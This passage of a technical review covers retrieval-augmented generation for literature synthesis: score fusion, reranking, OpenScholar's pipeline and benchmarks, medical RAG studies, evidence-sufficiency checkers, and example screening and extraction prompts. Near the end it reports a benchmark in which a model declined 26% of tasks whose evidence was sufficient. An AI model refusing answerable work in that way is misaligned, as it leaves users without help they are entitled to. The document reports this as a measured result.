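A program that runs both searches has to combine two ranked lists. It cannot simply add the scores because, as *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) points out, BM25 has no upper limit while the cosine never exceeds 1. If two passages had BM25 scores of 25 and 18 and cosines of 0.60 and 0.96, their totals would be 25.60 and 18.96, determined almost entirely by BM25.

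One solution is to rescale both sets of scores to the same range and take a weighted sum. *Ai2 Scholar QA* (Singh, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to OpenScholar that weights embeddings at 0.6 and BM25 at 0.4. The biomedical system in *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026) reverses these weights. Both teams chose their weights by testing on their own data, so a team building a tool for systematic reviews should expect to do the same.

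Reciprocal rank fusion avoids the problem by ignoring the scores and using only each passage's position in each list:

RRF(d) = Σᵣ 1 / (k + rankᵣ(d))

The sum runs over the lists r in which passage d appears, and k is a constant, usually 60. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a passage ranked third in the keyword list and seventh in the vector list scores 1/63 + 1/67, or about 0.031. A passage ranked first in one list and absent from the other scores 1/61, or about 0.016. The method favours passages that both searches find, which usually filters out noise. But it could also lower the rank of a trial that only the keyword search can find, for instance because the paper uses an early code name for the drug.

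OpenScholar pools candidates from three sources without merging their scores, and sorts them in the next step. The first source is its own datastore. The second is Semantic Scholar, Ai2's academic search engine, from which the program fetches the ten most cited papers for each keyword the language model generates from the question. The third is a web search restricted to academic sites such as PubMed. The pool can contain a thousand passages.

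### Reranking

A reranker is a model that takes the question and one passage together as input and scores how relevant the passage is. A bi-encoder compresses each passage into a vector without using the question. If the question concerns women with heart failure, a passage about a trial that enrolled only men may have a vector very similar to the question's, because the topic is the same. A reranker can compare "women" in the question with "men" in the passage. But it has to run separately for every pair of question and passage, so it is practical only for a shortlist.

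OpenScholar's reranker has 340 million weights, about three times as many as its retriever. To train it, Asai and colleagues had Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, write questions from paper abstracts and rate the top ten passages for each question from 1 to 5. They used passages rated 4 or 5 as examples of relevant text and those rated 1 or 2 as examples of irrelevant text, and discarded those rated 3. The reranker therefore learned relevance from one language model's ratings, with no labels from human experts.

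When ranking passages, OpenScholar also keeps at most three from any paper and scores those from highly cited papers higher. Favoring highly cited papers suits a researcher who wants an overview of a field, but in a systematic review it would lower the ranking of small, rarely cited trials, which models already tend to leave out when they write from memory.

For questions that require several papers, the ten best passages go into the prompt, with at most three from any one paper. The first draft can therefore draw on four to ten papers, whereas the reviews on dangerous pathogens mentioned earlier averaged 395 articles at the data extraction stage. A pipeline like this can answer a question about the literature, but it cannot replace screening, which has to find every eligible study.

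The choice of reranker seems to matter little. Singh and colleagues compared eight rerankers on 2,426 questions, and their nDCG@10 scores ranged only from 0.906 to 0.927, with the OpenScholar team's reranker scoring lowest. Whether reranking helps at all depends on what it adds to the first search. Reranking had little measurable effect in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, which the researchers attribute partly to a reranking signal that closely resembled the retriever's.

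### Building the prompt and citing the passages

The program now assembles a prompt from the instructions, the question and the selected passages, giving each passage a number or other identifier. As the model writes, it places a passage's identifier after the claim the passage is meant to support. The program can then look up each identifier and print the reference stored with that passage. The model does not need to write the authors, year or DOI itself, so these details can be wrong only if the database record is wrong.

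Developers also use instructions to limit citations to retrieved passages. Ai2 prompts *DR Tulu* (2025), a later system that searches over many steps, to cite only snippets that its searches have returned and never to invent one. A model may not follow such instructions, so developers can also use a program to reject any identifier that does not match a retrieved passage.

Scholar QA, the system that Singh and colleagues describe, adds a step between retrieval and writing, in which a language model copies the exact quotes relevant to the question from each paper's passages. The model then sorts the quotes by theme and writes the answer one theme at a time. Readers can often click a citation to see the relevant excerpt, so they can spot unsupported claims much more quickly.

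Singh and colleagues at first told the model to use only these quotes, but when the search returned poor passages, the model discussed the quotes instead of answering the question. They now let it write from memory when the passages are inadequate, provided it labels such claims "LLM Memory". This makes the answers more complete but reintroduces unsourced claims. For a systematic review, a plain statement that the search found nothing would be safer.

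### Self-feedback and training on the pipeline's own output

Ordinary RAG ends with the first draft. In OpenScholar, the model next writes up to three comments on its draft, for example that it covers results from only one kind of task. If a comment identifies missing content, the model also writes a new search query, and the program repeats the retrieval steps. The model then revises the draft for each comment in turn.

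In the last step, which Asai and colleagues call citation verification, the model checks whether the retrieved passages support each statement that needs a citation, and inserts a citation where a proper one is missing. Unlike a separate citation checker, the model is checking its own output, so it may repeat its original misreading. Inserting a citation is also risky when a claim is unsupported, and deleting the claim may be safer.

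The generator can be any capable language model. Asai and colleagues used GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, and also trained a much smaller one, OpenScholar-8B, with 8 billion weights. There was little suitable training data for literature synthesis, so they used the pipeline to produce it:

1. They selected 10,000 papers published after 2017 and had Llama 3.1 70B write literature-review questions from the abstracts.
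2. They ran the full pipeline on these questions with the same model, and kept the first drafts, the comments and the final answers.
3. The model compared each final answer with its first draft and kept the better one. It preferred the first draft about 20% of the time, because repeated editing had made the text redundant or worse.
4. The model rated the surviving answers on organisation and on factual and citation accuracy, and the researchers discarded any that scored below 4.5 out of 5 on either.
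5. They mixed the result with existing scientific and general training data, about 130,000 examples in all, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on it.

The small model learned from these examples to answer questions and to criticise and revise drafts. Llama 3.1 70B both wrote and graded the answers, so errors it could not detect probably passed into the training data.

### References that exist but do not support the text

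To test the system, the researchers built ScholarQABench, a benchmark with 2,967 questions written by experts in computer science, physics, biomedicine and neuroscience. For 100 computer science questions, experts listed the points a good answer should contain. For another 108 questions in several fields, they wrote full answers with citations, and each answer took almost an hour. The benchmark also includes three older sets of questions answerable from a single paper.

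Asai and colleagues counted how many of the papers cited by each of four models did not exist. Only one of the models, OpenScholar-8B, used retrieval.

| Model | Papers cited per answer, computer science | Fabricated | Papers cited per answer, biomedicine | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar-8B | 9.65 | 0% | 6.25 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 5.74 | 78.7% | 5.24 | 94.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.14 | 78.1% | 6.98 | 96.6% |
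| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.20 | 92.1% | 5.58 | 97.6% |

OpenScholar's lack of fabricated citations is due almost entirely to its design. The model cites by pointing to passages that the program has taken from real papers. A fabricated citation could get through only if the datastore contained a record of a nonexistent paper or the program accepted an identifier that matched no passage. The result confirms that this mechanism works, but it does not mean that the 8B model is more truthful than GPT-4o, because any model that could cite only retrieved passages should fabricate almost none.

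The comparison is also out of date. The GPT-4o in the table dates from May 2024, and the best models of 2026 fabricate far fewer references from memory. Commercial chatbots now have search tools. According to *Nature*'s coverage, quoted by Price (2026) in *Journal Article*, firms such as OpenAI adopted similar methods in the 14 months between OpenScholar's preprint and its publication.

Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026) describes OpenScholar as "hallucination-free", which is true only of fabricated citations. Asai and colleagues warn that its answers may still contain factual errors and unsupported information. On the computer science questions, OpenScholar-8B had a citation F1, which combines citation precision and recall, of 47.9 out of 100. OpenScholar with GPT-4o scored 39.5, and GPT-4o with ordinary RAG scored 31.1. Every paper on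 the list was real, but roughly half the time the automatic check found that the citation did not support the sentence or that a sentence lacked support.

In a typical example from a Scholar QA user, the answer made a claim about rats and cholesterol but cited a paper about rabbits.

The scores probably exaggerate the problem. A small language model checked each sentence against its own citations only, so a sentence counted as unsupported even if a citation in the next sentence supported it. A citation counted towards precision only if it was necessary as well as relevant. Scored the same way, the experts' own answers had a precision of 44.4 and a recall of 41.5, almost the same as OpenScholar-8B's 42.5 and 43.2 on those questions. The claim that OpenScholar cites as accurately as human experts is based on this comparison. It is hard to believe that more than half of the experts' citations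 were bad, since the meta-analysis described earlier found that medical authors misrepresent their sources in about 17% of cases. The comparison between the model and the experts is therefore more informative than either score alone.

The choice of model judge also affects scores. When Singh and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge citations, OpenScholar with GPT-4o scored 25.9, compared with the 39.5 that Asai and colleagues had reported. In the same test, Scholar QA scored 52.1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its generator and 48.1 with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On a later benchmark, *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), a simple retrieval pipeline scored up to 6.3 times as high on verifiability as OpenAI's DeepResearch, a commercial agent that searches the web and writes reports.

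### A caution about the correctness scores

OpenScholar-8B's answers to the computer science questions also scored 6.1% higher for correctness than GPT-4o's and 5.5% higher than those of PaperQA2, a literature-review agent that uses GPT-4o, according to Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026). With GPT-4o as its generator, OpenScholar beat GPT-4o alone by about 12%.

"Correctness" is a loose name for this measure. A model judge awards 60% of the score for the points that the experts listed and 40% for general qualities, which include length, citations and excerpts from sources. A model without retrieval loses marks on the general part even if what it writes is right. Singh and colleagues ran the test again and reported the experts' points separately:

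| System | Experts' points only | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from memory | 59.7 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B from memory | 52.4 | 48.6 |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 49.3 | 53.5 |
| Scholar QA with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.0 | 61.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet from memory | 61.5 | 55.9 |

GPT-4o has an unfair advantage in the middle column because the experts saw its answers before they finalised their lists. Llama had no such advantage and still covered more of the experts' points than OpenScholar did. Claude also covered slightly more without retrieval than it did within Scholar QA. On these questions, the retrieval systems therefore led because they scored higher on citations and other general qualities, and there is no sign that they covered more of the content.

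Retrieval is still useful, since a reviewer cannot use a claim without a source. The result may also apply only to well-known topics in computer science, where models' training already covers a good deal. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) reports that the benchmark's computer science questions have since evolved into a new set, ScholarQA-CS2, which is one of the 11 tests in *AstaBench* (2025).

### What each component contributes

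Asai and colleagues ran an ablation, removing one component at a time and repeating the test on the computer science questions. In the table, "attribution" is the final citation check, and "without training" means the original Llama 3.1 8B replaced the fine-tuned version.

| System | Correctness | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar-8B, complete | 51.3 | 47.9 |
| Without training | 49.4 | 42.3 |
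| Without reranking | 49.6 | 28.2 |
| Without feedback | 51.1 | 50.2 |
| Without attribution | 49.3 | 44.0 |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o, complete | 57.7 | 39.5 |
| Without reranking | 52.4 | 22.9 |
| Without feedback | 55.1 | 31.0 |
| Without attribution | 55.6 | 30.6 |

Reranking had by far the largest effect on citations. Without it, the citation score fell by almost 20 points for the 8B model and almost 17 for GPT-4o. OpenScholar's candidates come from three different searches, and only the reranker compares them on one scale. This may explain why reranking matters more here than in systems with a single search. But the 8B model's correctness dropped by less than two points. It could apparently still write a reasonable answer from memory or weaker passages, but those passages no longer supported what it wrote.

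Removing feedback raised the 8B model's citation score from 47.9 to 50.2 but lowered GPT-4o's by 8.5 points. Asai and colleagues conclude that stronger models benefit more from criticising their own work. Another possible reason is that the 8B model had trained on answers that had already been through the feedback process, so its first drafts had less room for improvement. Each revision could also add a sentence that no passage supported. The 2.3-point rise is small for a test of 100 questions and may be due to chance, but developers still have reason to test whether self-feedback helps their own model, since every round takes time and money.

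The pipeline improved Llama 3.1 8B's citation score more than fine-tuning did. Without fine-tuning, the model scored 26.1 with ordinary RAG and 42.3 with the complete pipeline. Fine-tuning added another 5.6 points, raising the score to 47.9.

Fine-tuning made a clearer difference when the prompt contained more passages. The original Llama 3.1 8B gave more correct answers with ten passages than with five, but beyond ten its correctness and citations both got worse. Its citation F1 eventually fell to about 10, even though the model accepts prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, far more than 25 passages require. OpenScholar-8B performed well with up to 20 passages, and both it and the larger Llama 3.1 70B kept a citation F1 of around 40. Bennani, who also used a model with about 8 billion weights, found that quality declined once the retrieved text exceeded roughly 2,500 tokens, which is less than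 ten of OpenScholar's passages. These limits apply to small models from around 2024. A team with a newer model would need to measure that model's limit, because the amount of text a model accepts is a poor guide to how much it can use.

### Comparison with answers by experts

Sixteen scientists compared the systems' answers with expert-written answers to the 108 questions. Twelve of the sixteen had also written answers, but nobody judged a response to their own question.

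| System | Preferred to the expert's answer | Tie | Expert's answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from memory | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% |
| OpenScholar-8B | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% |

The scientists mainly liked how much OpenScholar's answers covered. The answers were also much longer than the experts'. Times Higher Education reports that in the *Nature* version, the two OpenScholar systems averaged 1,447 and 706 words, while the experts averaged 424. People often prefer longer answers, so length alone might have explained the result.

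To test whether length explained the preference, the researchers had GPT-4o shorten the answers that OpenScholar with GPT-4o gave to 50 of the questions, to an average of 333 words. The scientists preferred the shortened answers to the experts' answers, or rated the two as tied, 75% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the full-length answers, so length seems to explain little of the preference. The researchers did not repeat the test with OpenScholar-8B, whose lead over the experts was much smaller.

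A preference is weak evidence of accuracy. The scientists spent about five minutes on each comparison, and Asai and colleagues acknowledge that the scientists may have paid more attention to writing quality than to factual errors or citations. In a sample of 59 written explanations, 29% gave coverage as a reason for the choice and only 9% mentioned citations. Some scientists who mentioned citations complained that OpenScholar had cited outdated papers or overlooked more representative ones. One physicist preferred OpenScholar's answer on cooling nanoparticles for its detail, but noted that it cited theoretical papers to support statements about experimental techniques.

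## When retrieval makes answers more accurate and when it does not

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) found that retrieval made medical answers slightly less accurate on average. The study checked the statements in the answers, which can be wrong even when they cite a real paper. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B responded, with and without retrieval, to 100 questions that patients had sent to doctors through an online service and 100 case descriptions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Eighteen medical experts made 80,502 judgements about the passages the search returned, the passages the models cited, and the statements in the 800 answers.

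The researchers surveyed 29 papers on medical RAG and built a typical system. A bi-encoder trained on PubMed searches retrieved passages from PubMed, Wikipedia, clinical guidelines, textbooks and StatPearls, a clinical reference work. The system put the 16 highest-ranked passages into the prompt, without the reranking and self-feedback that OpenScholar uses.

### Losses at each stage

Each question came with a reference answer, divided into statements that a correct answer must contain. There were 1,925 of these essential statements, and the experts compared each one with all 16 passages for its question. They counted a passage as relevant if it supported at least one statement, even partly. Kim and colleagues then calculated two measures for the first *k* passages in the ranking:

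precision at *k* = relevant passages among the first *k* / *k*

coverage at *k* = essential statements supported by the first *k* passages / all essential statements

Suppose the answer to a question needs five essential statements and the search returns 16 passages. Four of them are relevant, but all four support the same statement about the dose. Precision at 16 is 4/16, or 25%, and coverage at 16 is 1/5, or 20%. Retrieving more passages cannot lower coverage, but it often lowers precision.

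In the experiment, precision at 16 was 22% and coverage was 33%. For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant. The search did worse on the exam questions (15% precision and 26% coverage), probably because their long case histories contain many details that can lead to irrelevant results.

The models then missed many of the relevant passages that the search had found and cited irrelevant ones. On average, the 16 passages included about 3.5 relevant ones. GPT-4o cited 1.8 of these and 2.6 irrelevant passages, while Llama cited 1.2 relevant and 1.6 irrelevant passages. Counting only the passages that the models cited lowers coverage of the essential statements by nearly another 10 percentage points.

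Both models also gave references that the search had not returned. These made up 10% of GPT-4o's references and 38% of Llama's. The researchers could not find 77% of these Llama references online, so about 29% of all Llama's references were untraceable even with retrieval. A program that rejects any reference outside the retrieved set would have removed them.

With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers that had no factual errors fell from 68% to 62%, and Llama's share fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. The share of statements that were correct fell by less than two percentage points for both models. A typical answer contained about 20 statements, so if 98% of statements are correct and errors occur independently, only about two-thirds of answers will be entirely correct.

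GPT-4o's drop of six points is 12 answers out of 200. If the two sets of answers were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.8 points, so the drop could be due to chance. The comparison is probably somewhat more precise than that because both sets used the same questions. Completeness also fell for both models, most clearly for Llama, whose coverage of the essential statements fell by 5.4 points. The results are good evidence that this kind of retrieval did not help, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

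The experts often disagreed about factuality. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.51 for factuality and 0.76 for the relevance of passages. The same expert judged all four answers to a question, so differences in strictness between experts should not bias the comparison of answers with and without retrieval. However, inconsistent judgements still make small effects harder to detect.

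### When a relevant passage helps

When GPT-4o cited a relevant passage, 97.1% of its statements were correct, compared with 95.2% when it cited an irrelevant one. For Llama, the figures were 93.8% and 85.5%. Relevant passages may not have caused all of these differences, because questions with plenty of relevant literature may also be easier to answer from memory.

The results for completeness offer a better comparison, because they follow the same essential statements with and without retrieval:

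| What happened to the evidence for a statement | GPT-4o: covered without → with retrieval | Llama 3.1 8B: covered without → with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| The search found it and the model cited it | 68.2% → 71.7% | 50.5% → 56.9% |
| The search found it but the model did not cite it | 65.3% → 60.6% | 57.2% → 56.0% |
| The search did not find it | 64.2% → 62.1% | 51.3% → 44.8% |

Retrieval helped when the search found the evidence and the models cited it. When the search missed the evidence, or the models did not cite it, they left out facts that they had included without retrieval. The search found support for only a third of the statements, so the losses outweighed the gains.

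Some errors came from passages that were accurate but did not apply to the question. Without retrieval, GPT-4o correctly called a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL normal, but it called the level abnormal after the search returned a passage with an upper limit of 25 that did not fit the case. When someone asked how long this year's flu usually lasts, the retrieved passages led both models to describe the length of the flu season. When asked whether poison ivy is contagious, Llama described the Batman character Poison Ivy. A reviewer would spot the last error at once but could miss the prolactin error because the number appears properly sourced.

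### Filtering passages and rewriting queries

Kim and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on the experts' relevance judgements and used it to filter out irrelevant passages before the main model wrote its answer. Second, they had the model answer the question without retrieval and used that answer as the search query. The trained filter classified 32% of the passages found this way as relevant, compared with 13% of those found using the original questions.

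With both changes, retrieval raised Llama's accuracy by up to 12.0 points on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and by up to 8.2 points on the harder MedXpertQA. GPT-4o gained 3.4 and 6.6 points on the same sets, but nothing on three others, where it was already right more than 86% of the time.

These are the best results from tests with six different numbers of passages, so they somewhat overstate what a user should expect. The two changes also account for only part of the gain on MedMCQA, where ordinary retrieval with 32 passages had already raised Llama's accuracy by 9.2 of the 12.0 points. On MedQA, a set of US licensing exam questions, Llama was always less accurate with ordinary retrieval than alone, while the combined system was up to 9.0 points more accurate than Llama alone.

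Neither remedy transfers easily to a systematic review. The trained filter kept only 66% of the relevant passages, and GPT-4o, which was not trained for the task, kept 32%. A filter that discards a third of the relevant material may improve a short answer, but it would be unacceptable for screening. Searching with the model's draft answer could also favour studies that support that answer. If the draft answer is that drug X prevents deaths, the search may give a lower rank to trials that showed no benefit.

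### Can models use the right documents?

Better retrieval will not help if models cannot use what it finds. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) tested five open models from 2024, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on ten sets of biomedical questions. Retrieval usually changed scores by only one or two points, and the choice of model mattered more than the choice of search method. On multiple-choice questions, retrieval often made the smaller models worse.

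The main exception was BioASQ, a set of questions that experts wrote from the PubMed literature. When the program searched PubMed abstracts, Llama 3.1 8B's ROUGE-L score rose from 21.7 to 27.4 and Llama 3.1 70B's from 21.9 to 29.0. BioASQ resembles evidence synthesis more closely than the exam questions do, because its answers come from particular papers and the program searched a collection of such papers. However, ROUGE-L measures how much wording an answer shares with the expert's answer, so a model might score higher simply by copying phrases from the abstracts.

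The researchers also ran a test close to oracle retrieval, in which the model receives exactly the right documents. They chose 100 yes/no/maybe research questions for which a model judge rated the information retrieved by every search method as sufficient. With passages from BM25, accuracy rose from 41% to 66% for Llama 3.1 70B but fell from 38% to 35% for Qwen2.5 72B, a model of almost the same size.

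When Nourbakhsh and colleagues added 20 unrelated documents, Llama's accuracy fell from 66% to 26%. That is below the roughly 33% expected from guessing randomly among three answers, so the model may have lost track of the task or the required format rather than simply misreading the evidence. The researchers acknowledge that they did not directly measure whether the models used the evidence.

Longer prompts affected the models differently. On multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 8B did best with five retrieved documents, while Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 70B did best with at least 25. Mistral 7B's score fell steadily beyond three documents, to 51% with 25 or more. A limit on retrieved documents that suits one model could therefore deprive another of useful evidence. These results are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

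### A meta-analysis with the opposite result

In a meta-analysis published in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association* (JAMIA) in April 2025, Siru Liu, Allison McCoy and Adam Wright pooled studies that compared language models with and without retrieval on clinical tasks. They found a clear benefit from retrieval, with a pooled odds ratio of 1.35 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.53). Odds here are the probability of a correct answer divided by the probability of an incorrect one, so a model that answers 60% of questions correctly has odds of 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. Multiplying those odds by 1.35 gives about 2.03, which corresponds to 67% correct.

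The results for GPT-4o can be put on the same scale. A fall from 68% to 62% of answers without errors gives

odds ratio = (0.62/0.38) / (0.68/0.32) ≈ 0.77

If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.51 to 1.16, which does not overlap the interval in the meta-analysis. The two results can still be compatible, because a pooled odds ratio is an average across different models, document collections and tasks. Its confidence interval shows how precisely the researchers estimated that average, and the effects in individual studies can vary much more widely.

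The outcomes also differ, because Kim and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it contained any factual error, whereas many clinical tests score only the final choice or diagnosis. When Kim's team scored the final choice on the full set of exam questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 71.1% to 70.5%. This is an odds ratio of about 0.97, which is still below the pooled estimate but much closer to no effect.

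Retrieval seems to help most when a model lacks the relevant knowledge and the document collection contains it. Two studies from 2025 show such gains. *Retrieval-augmented generation elevates local LLM quality in radiology contrast media consultation* tested Llama 3.2 11B on 100 invented consultations about the dyes patients receive before scans. Retrieval reduced the share of answers with hallucinations from 8% to 0%. In the *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark*, retrieval raised Gemini 2.5's accuracy from 52% to 66%, but the researchers warn that they knew what kinds of documents would help because they had written the benchmark. A team that builds a collection for a narrow task has the same advantage. Using it is legitimate in practice, but it makes the result a poor guide to other tasks.

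Retrieval helps stronger models less. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* reports that retrieval improved the accuracy of every main model tested except the best one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose accuracy fell from 51% to 49%. In a study of questions about preventing heart infections, discussed in *Re*, a letter to a dental journal (Mourão and Juliasse, 2026), retrieval lowered the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro and brought no significant improvement across all the models. A meta-analysis of tests on older or weaker models could therefore overstate the benefit for current ones. This concern applies less to new evidence, because even a current model's training data excludes the results of trials published after it was trained.

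*Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation* (Patel, Khand and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of clinical systems, also found improvements. It attributes the size of the benefit mainly to how well the method fits the task, the quality of the document collection and prompt design. Only 29% of the studies it covered reported validation on outside data.

### What researchers measure

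Most studies of medical RAG cannot show why retrieval helped or failed. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), a scoping review in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, describes the methods of 157 studies from January 2024 to May 2026 but does not pool their results.

| What the researchers evaluated | Share of the 157 studies |
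|---|---|
| Quality of the retrieved evidence, separately from the answer | 29.9% |
| Whether the retrieved evidence supported the output | 26.1% |
| Support for individual claims, sentences or citations | 14.0% |
| Whether citations were real, accurate and supportive | 7.6% |
| How the system handled contradictory evidence | 5.7% |

About 70% of the studies did not evaluate retrieval separately. If such a study finds no improvement, readers cannot tell whether the search missed the evidence or the model failed to use it, and these problems need different fixes. A study that reports higher accuracy without checking whether the retrieved text supports the answers has a similar gap, because the model may have relied on what it learned in training.

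People judged the output in 94 of the 157 studies, but only 26 of those 94 reported how well the judges agreed. Most other studies would therefore not have revealed a weakness like the moderate agreement on factuality that Kim and colleagues reported. Of the 157 studies, 89% took place entirely offline, with no test in actual work.

### Judging whether the evidence is sufficient

Retrieved passages can be relevant to a question without containing enough information to answer it. Suppose a reviewer asks whether drug X prevents deaths in women. One passage gives the result for all participants, and another states that 40% of them were women. Both are relevant, but together they do not give the result for women. A well-designed system would report that the evidence is insufficient or search again.

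Models often fail to notice gaps in the retrieved evidence. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) cites work by Joren and colleagues, who found that large models tend to answer even when the evidence is insufficient, and that small models sometimes decline to answer or make errors even when it is sufficient. In one fact-checking competition, no system scored above 0.1 on the categories for missing and conflicting evidence.

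The amount of text may itself make a model too confident. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) tested questions that require a chain of three facts. When the model had only the first two facts, its confidence that it could answer was 0.71, but it succeeded 6% of the time. A confidence estimator trained on both complete and incomplete sets of evidence gave an estimate of 0.16 in the same situation. An estimator trained only on complete sets did worse because it had learned which questions were hard but had seen no examples of missing evidence.

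A separate model can also check whether the evidence is sufficient. *SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) describes a checker that receives a question, a proposed answer and the retrieved passages. A small model compares the answer with each passage and estimates the probability that the passage supports it, refutes it or does neither. A second program combines these estimates and labels the whole set as supporting the answer, refuting it or being insufficient. It does not rely on the highest score alone, because a set with one convincing passage can still lack another necessary fact, or on the average alone, because several irrelevant passages could outweigh a clear refutation.

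The researchers tested the checker on 4,026 examples, many of which they made by removing or replacing facts. It scored 0.91 on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, while GPT-4o scored 0.73 as a judge. A simpler model that read all the passages at once scored 0.89, so the checker's main advantage is that people can inspect how it reached its label.

The ranking reversed when Qiu and colleagues used HaluBench, an existing collection of sound and hallucinated answers. GPT-4o scored 0.74 at detecting the hallucinated answers, and the new checker scored 0.33. A checker that is good at noticing facts researchers have deliberately removed may therefore not be good at catching the errors models actually make. A review team would need to test a checker on real mistakes from the team's own pipeline.

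Stricter systems also decline questions they could answer. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 correctly declined every task with contradictory evidence, but it also declined 26% of tasks with sufficient evidence, the highest rate among the models tested. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) reports that instructing small models to decline does not reliably work when a passage contains a false answer.

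Most of these tests give each question a single verdict. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) points out this limitation and scores the parts of a question separately. This suits evidence synthesis, where the retrieved papers may report deaths but not side effects. The model should then give the result for deaths and say that evidence on side effects is missing. A single verdict on the whole question would be wrong about one of those parts.

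### Failures that matter more in a review

Coverage treats every statement as equally important, but a meta-analysis gives some studies far more weight than others. Suppose four trials measured how much drug X lowers blood pressure. Three small trials each found a reduction of 4 mm Hg with a standard error of 2, so each has a weight of 1/2² = 0.25. A large trial found a reduction of 1 mm Hg with a standard error of 0.5, which gives it a weight of 1/0.5² = 4. The pooled reduction is

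(3 × 0.25 × 4 + 4 × 1) / (3 × 0.25 + 4) = 7/4.75 ≈ 1.5 mm Hg

If a search misses only the large trial, it still finds three of the four studies, but the pooled reduction becomes 4 mm Hg. No step that uses only the retrieved passages can detect this error, because the three small trials agree with one another and a checker would correctly conclude that they support the answer. To find the missing trial, the team has to search more thoroughly, for example in trial registries and reference lists.

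A system that searches only abstracts can also miss relevant trials. Suppose ten trials recorded headaches. Four found an increase and mentioned it in their abstracts, while six found no increase and reported this only in a table. The system would find only the four trials that showed harm. Tests cannot reveal this problem if their questions can be answered from an abstract, or if they start with the right studies already selected, as in *MedMeta* (2026), a benchmark for writing the conclusions of meta-analyses.

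Full papers contain more of the data, but a RAG system may still select the wrong passages from them. *Closing the screening gap but not the writing gap* (2026) describes a system that stored the full text of selected papers on liver disease and used OpenAI's o1 to draft meta-analyses from it, but the drafts still fell short, as the title indicates. For data extraction, it is safer to process each included paper separately so that a long or highly ranked paper cannot displace another.

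A search can have high precision and still return several articles about the same trial. If it returns three articles on the same 500 patients, all three count as relevant, and a model may write that three trials agree. OpenScholar's limit of three passages per paper does not prevent this, because each article counts as a separate paper. Deleting two of the articles could lose data, since one may report deaths and another side effects. The program needs to group the articles by trial registration number, or by details such as sites and dates, and extract the data once for each trial.

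Contradictory results also need different treatment in a review than in a question-answering test, where declining to answer may be correct when two sources disagree about a fact. Trials in a meta-analysis often disagree by chance or because they enrolled different patients, and reviewers have to combine them and explain the variation. A system that declines to answer whenever the evidence conflicts would fail on many ordinary reviews, while one that follows the highest-ranked trial would hide the disagreement.

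## Zero-shot, few-shot and chain-of-thought prompts

Reviewers use prompts to instruct a model what to do with the text that retrieval supplies. A zero-shot prompt contains only instructions, while a few-shot prompt adds a few worked examples. Either kind can also include an instruction to reason step by step before answering, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. Reviewers can change a prompt in minutes, without training a model or building a search system, and the effect can be large. In one screening experiment, rewriting the prompt raised the same model's sensitivity from 30% to 94.5%.

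### The parts of a prompt

That experiment comes from Cao, Sang and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting is all you need*, who give the full wording of the prompts they tested. Their final prompt for abstracts, Abstract ScreenPrompt, contains the review's objectives, the inclusion and exclusion criteria, the abstract, and instructions on how to reason and how to answer. Here is an invented prompt with the same parts:

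> This review asks whether drug X reduces deaths from any cause in adults with heart failure.
>
> Include a study only if (1) the participants were adults with heart failure, (2) the investigators assigned them at random to drug X or a placebo, and (3) follow-up lasted at least six months.
>
> Exclude a study if (4) it was in animals or (5) it reports no original data.
>
> Title and abstract: [text of the record]
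>
> For each criterion in turn, write "met", "not met" or "unclear" and give your reason. Abstracts leave out many details, so if the abstract does not mention something, write "unclear".
>
> On the last line, write EXCLUDE if any of criteria 1 to 3 is not met or if criterion 4 or 5 is met. Otherwise write INCLUDE.

The prompt includes the first line because Cao and colleagues found that a model given only the criteria sometimes inferred the wrong purpose for the review. The rule about "unclear" sends doubtful records to full-text screening. The fixed last line lets a program read the decision. The prompt has no criterion about reporting deaths because a trial may report them only in a table.

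An extraction prompt depends more on definitions. Kataoka, Takayama and colleagues (2025), in *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3*, use sample size as their example. Their prompt asks for the number of people recruited at the start and warns against giving the number in each arm or the number analysed. An invented prompt for the trial of drug X could read:

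> From the article below, extract two items for each treatment group.
>
> Patients randomised: the number assigned to the group at the start, not the number analysed.
>
> Deaths: the number of patients who died from any cause during follow-up. Do not give deaths from heart disease alone.
>
> For each item, first copy the sentence or table row that contains the number. Then give the number. If the article does not report the item, write "not reported". Do not estimate or calculate a value.
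>
> Article: [full text]

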